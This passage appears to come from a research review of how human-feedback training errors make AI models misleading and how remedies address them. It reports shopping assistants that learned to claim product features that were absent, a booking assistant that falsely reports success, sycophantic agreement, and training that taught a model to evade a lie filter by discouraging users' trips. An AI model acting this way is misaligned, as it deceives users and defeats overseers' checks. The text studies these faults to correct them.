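We can work out the last case with the logistic curve from the Bradley–Terry model. With the summary, the person expects the better setting to be worth 4 and the other 0, picks correctly 98.2% of the time and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, the better setting is equally likely to turn out to be worth 1 or 7. The person picks correctly 73.1% of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9% when it is worth 7, for an average of 3.86. The summary is slightly better here, but the manual is better for people whose choices are much more random.

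Most of these reasons disappear if the assistant and the person can communicate. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant can tell the person everything it knows, and the person can tell the assistant what they want, at least one of their best joint strategies involves no interference. The proof assumes the person chooses well, so the assistant may still have reason to simplify things for someone who makes mistakes. A person who knows the assistant's strategy can also keep accurate beliefs by taking the hidden information into account.

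These results help to judge real assistants, such as the booking assistant. It could easily tell the user about the error, and the user needs to know about it to book another flight, so hiding it only improves the assistant's rating. But all these results are about an assistant that pursues the person's true reward. An assistant that has learned the wrong reward may hide things for what seem to be the same reasons and do harm.

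### Which remedy removes which error

Collecting more ratings reduces random error but not systematic error. Correcting systematic error requires giving raters different information, choosing different raters or changing how the agent interprets their answers.

**Later judgements** help when people misjudge an outcome they will eventually see. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that knew the features of three products, while the customer did not. When simulated customers rated the conversation immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the true value of their choices fell below zero. The assistant had learned to claim, for example, that a television had a feature it lacked. In the alternative method, a language model simulated what happened after the purchase, and the customer rated the assistant after seeing this.

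They then tested both assistants with 200 people, who first rated the assistant and then learned whether their purchase met their requirements:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

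The two assistants received nearly the same immediate ratings. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation helps if its predictions don't depend on what the assistant told the customer, because then the assistant can't improve the predicted outcome by lying.

Later judgements can still miss harm that nobody discovers. In this experiment, people who bought nothing received no further information. Under a similar rating scheme, users would discover that an assistant had falsely claimed to book a flight, but they might never learn that a trip it talked them out of would have been good.

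**Independent raters** remove errors that come from a rater's personal stake in the conversation. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people who share a false belief tend to reward answers that confirm it, so having someone other than the user rate the answers should make reward models less sycophantic. They haven't tested this. Independent raters also make it harder for a model to target vulnerable users. But raters who see only the chat will still believe the false claim that the booking succeeded, so they need to see the error message.

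Feedback can also depend on who judges which items. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) studies an organisation that uses people's past judgements to decide which items to send them. Everyone answers truthfully and does the same amount of work as before, and each item gets the same number of judgements. In experiments on the safety of conversational AI and on hazards in videos, the assignments could still change the scores a model learned.

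Replacing people with a language model removes some human biases but may add others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with automated judges whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than when the instructions played those values down.

**Modelling the rater's beliefs** corrects how the agent interprets ratings. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats feedback as a judgement of what the person believes happened. Suppose a successful booking is worth 10 to a user and a failed one −5. A user who reads "Your flight is booked" and is 95% sure that this is true gives a rating that reflects an expected value of 9.25. If the booking actually failed, an agent that ignores the user's beliefs assigns a value of 9.25 to a failed booking with a false message.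 An agent that models those beliefs can infer from this rating and ratings of honest reports that the failed booking is worth −5, whatever the message said. If it also counts what the user does next, it values an honest report above the false message, because a user who knows the booking failed can book another flight.

This requires an accurate model of what users believe. If the agent wrongly assumes that users check every booking, it will again interpret their approval as approval of the failure.

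**Correcting the reward** can stop training from increasing a known fault. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps agreement with false beliefs at its starting level. In the booking example, a penalty of 0.6 points for a false claim of success exactly cancels the extra approval, so the rate of false claims stays at 1%. They haven't tested this penalty, though they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy. The program has to detect the fault reliably, and training may teach the policy to avoid detection. This happened when filtering stopped lies about bookings but encouraged the model to discourage users from taking their trips.

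**Limiting optimisation** reduces the damage from errors that nobody has identified. With a KL weight of 1 instead of 0.1, the booking assistant makes false claims 1.8% of the time instead of 80%. That is still more often than before training, and the limit also holds back improvements that users want. If each new round of training starts from the previous policy, the odds of a false claim rise by a factor of 1.8 per round. After ten rounds, the assistant would again make false claims about 80% of the time.
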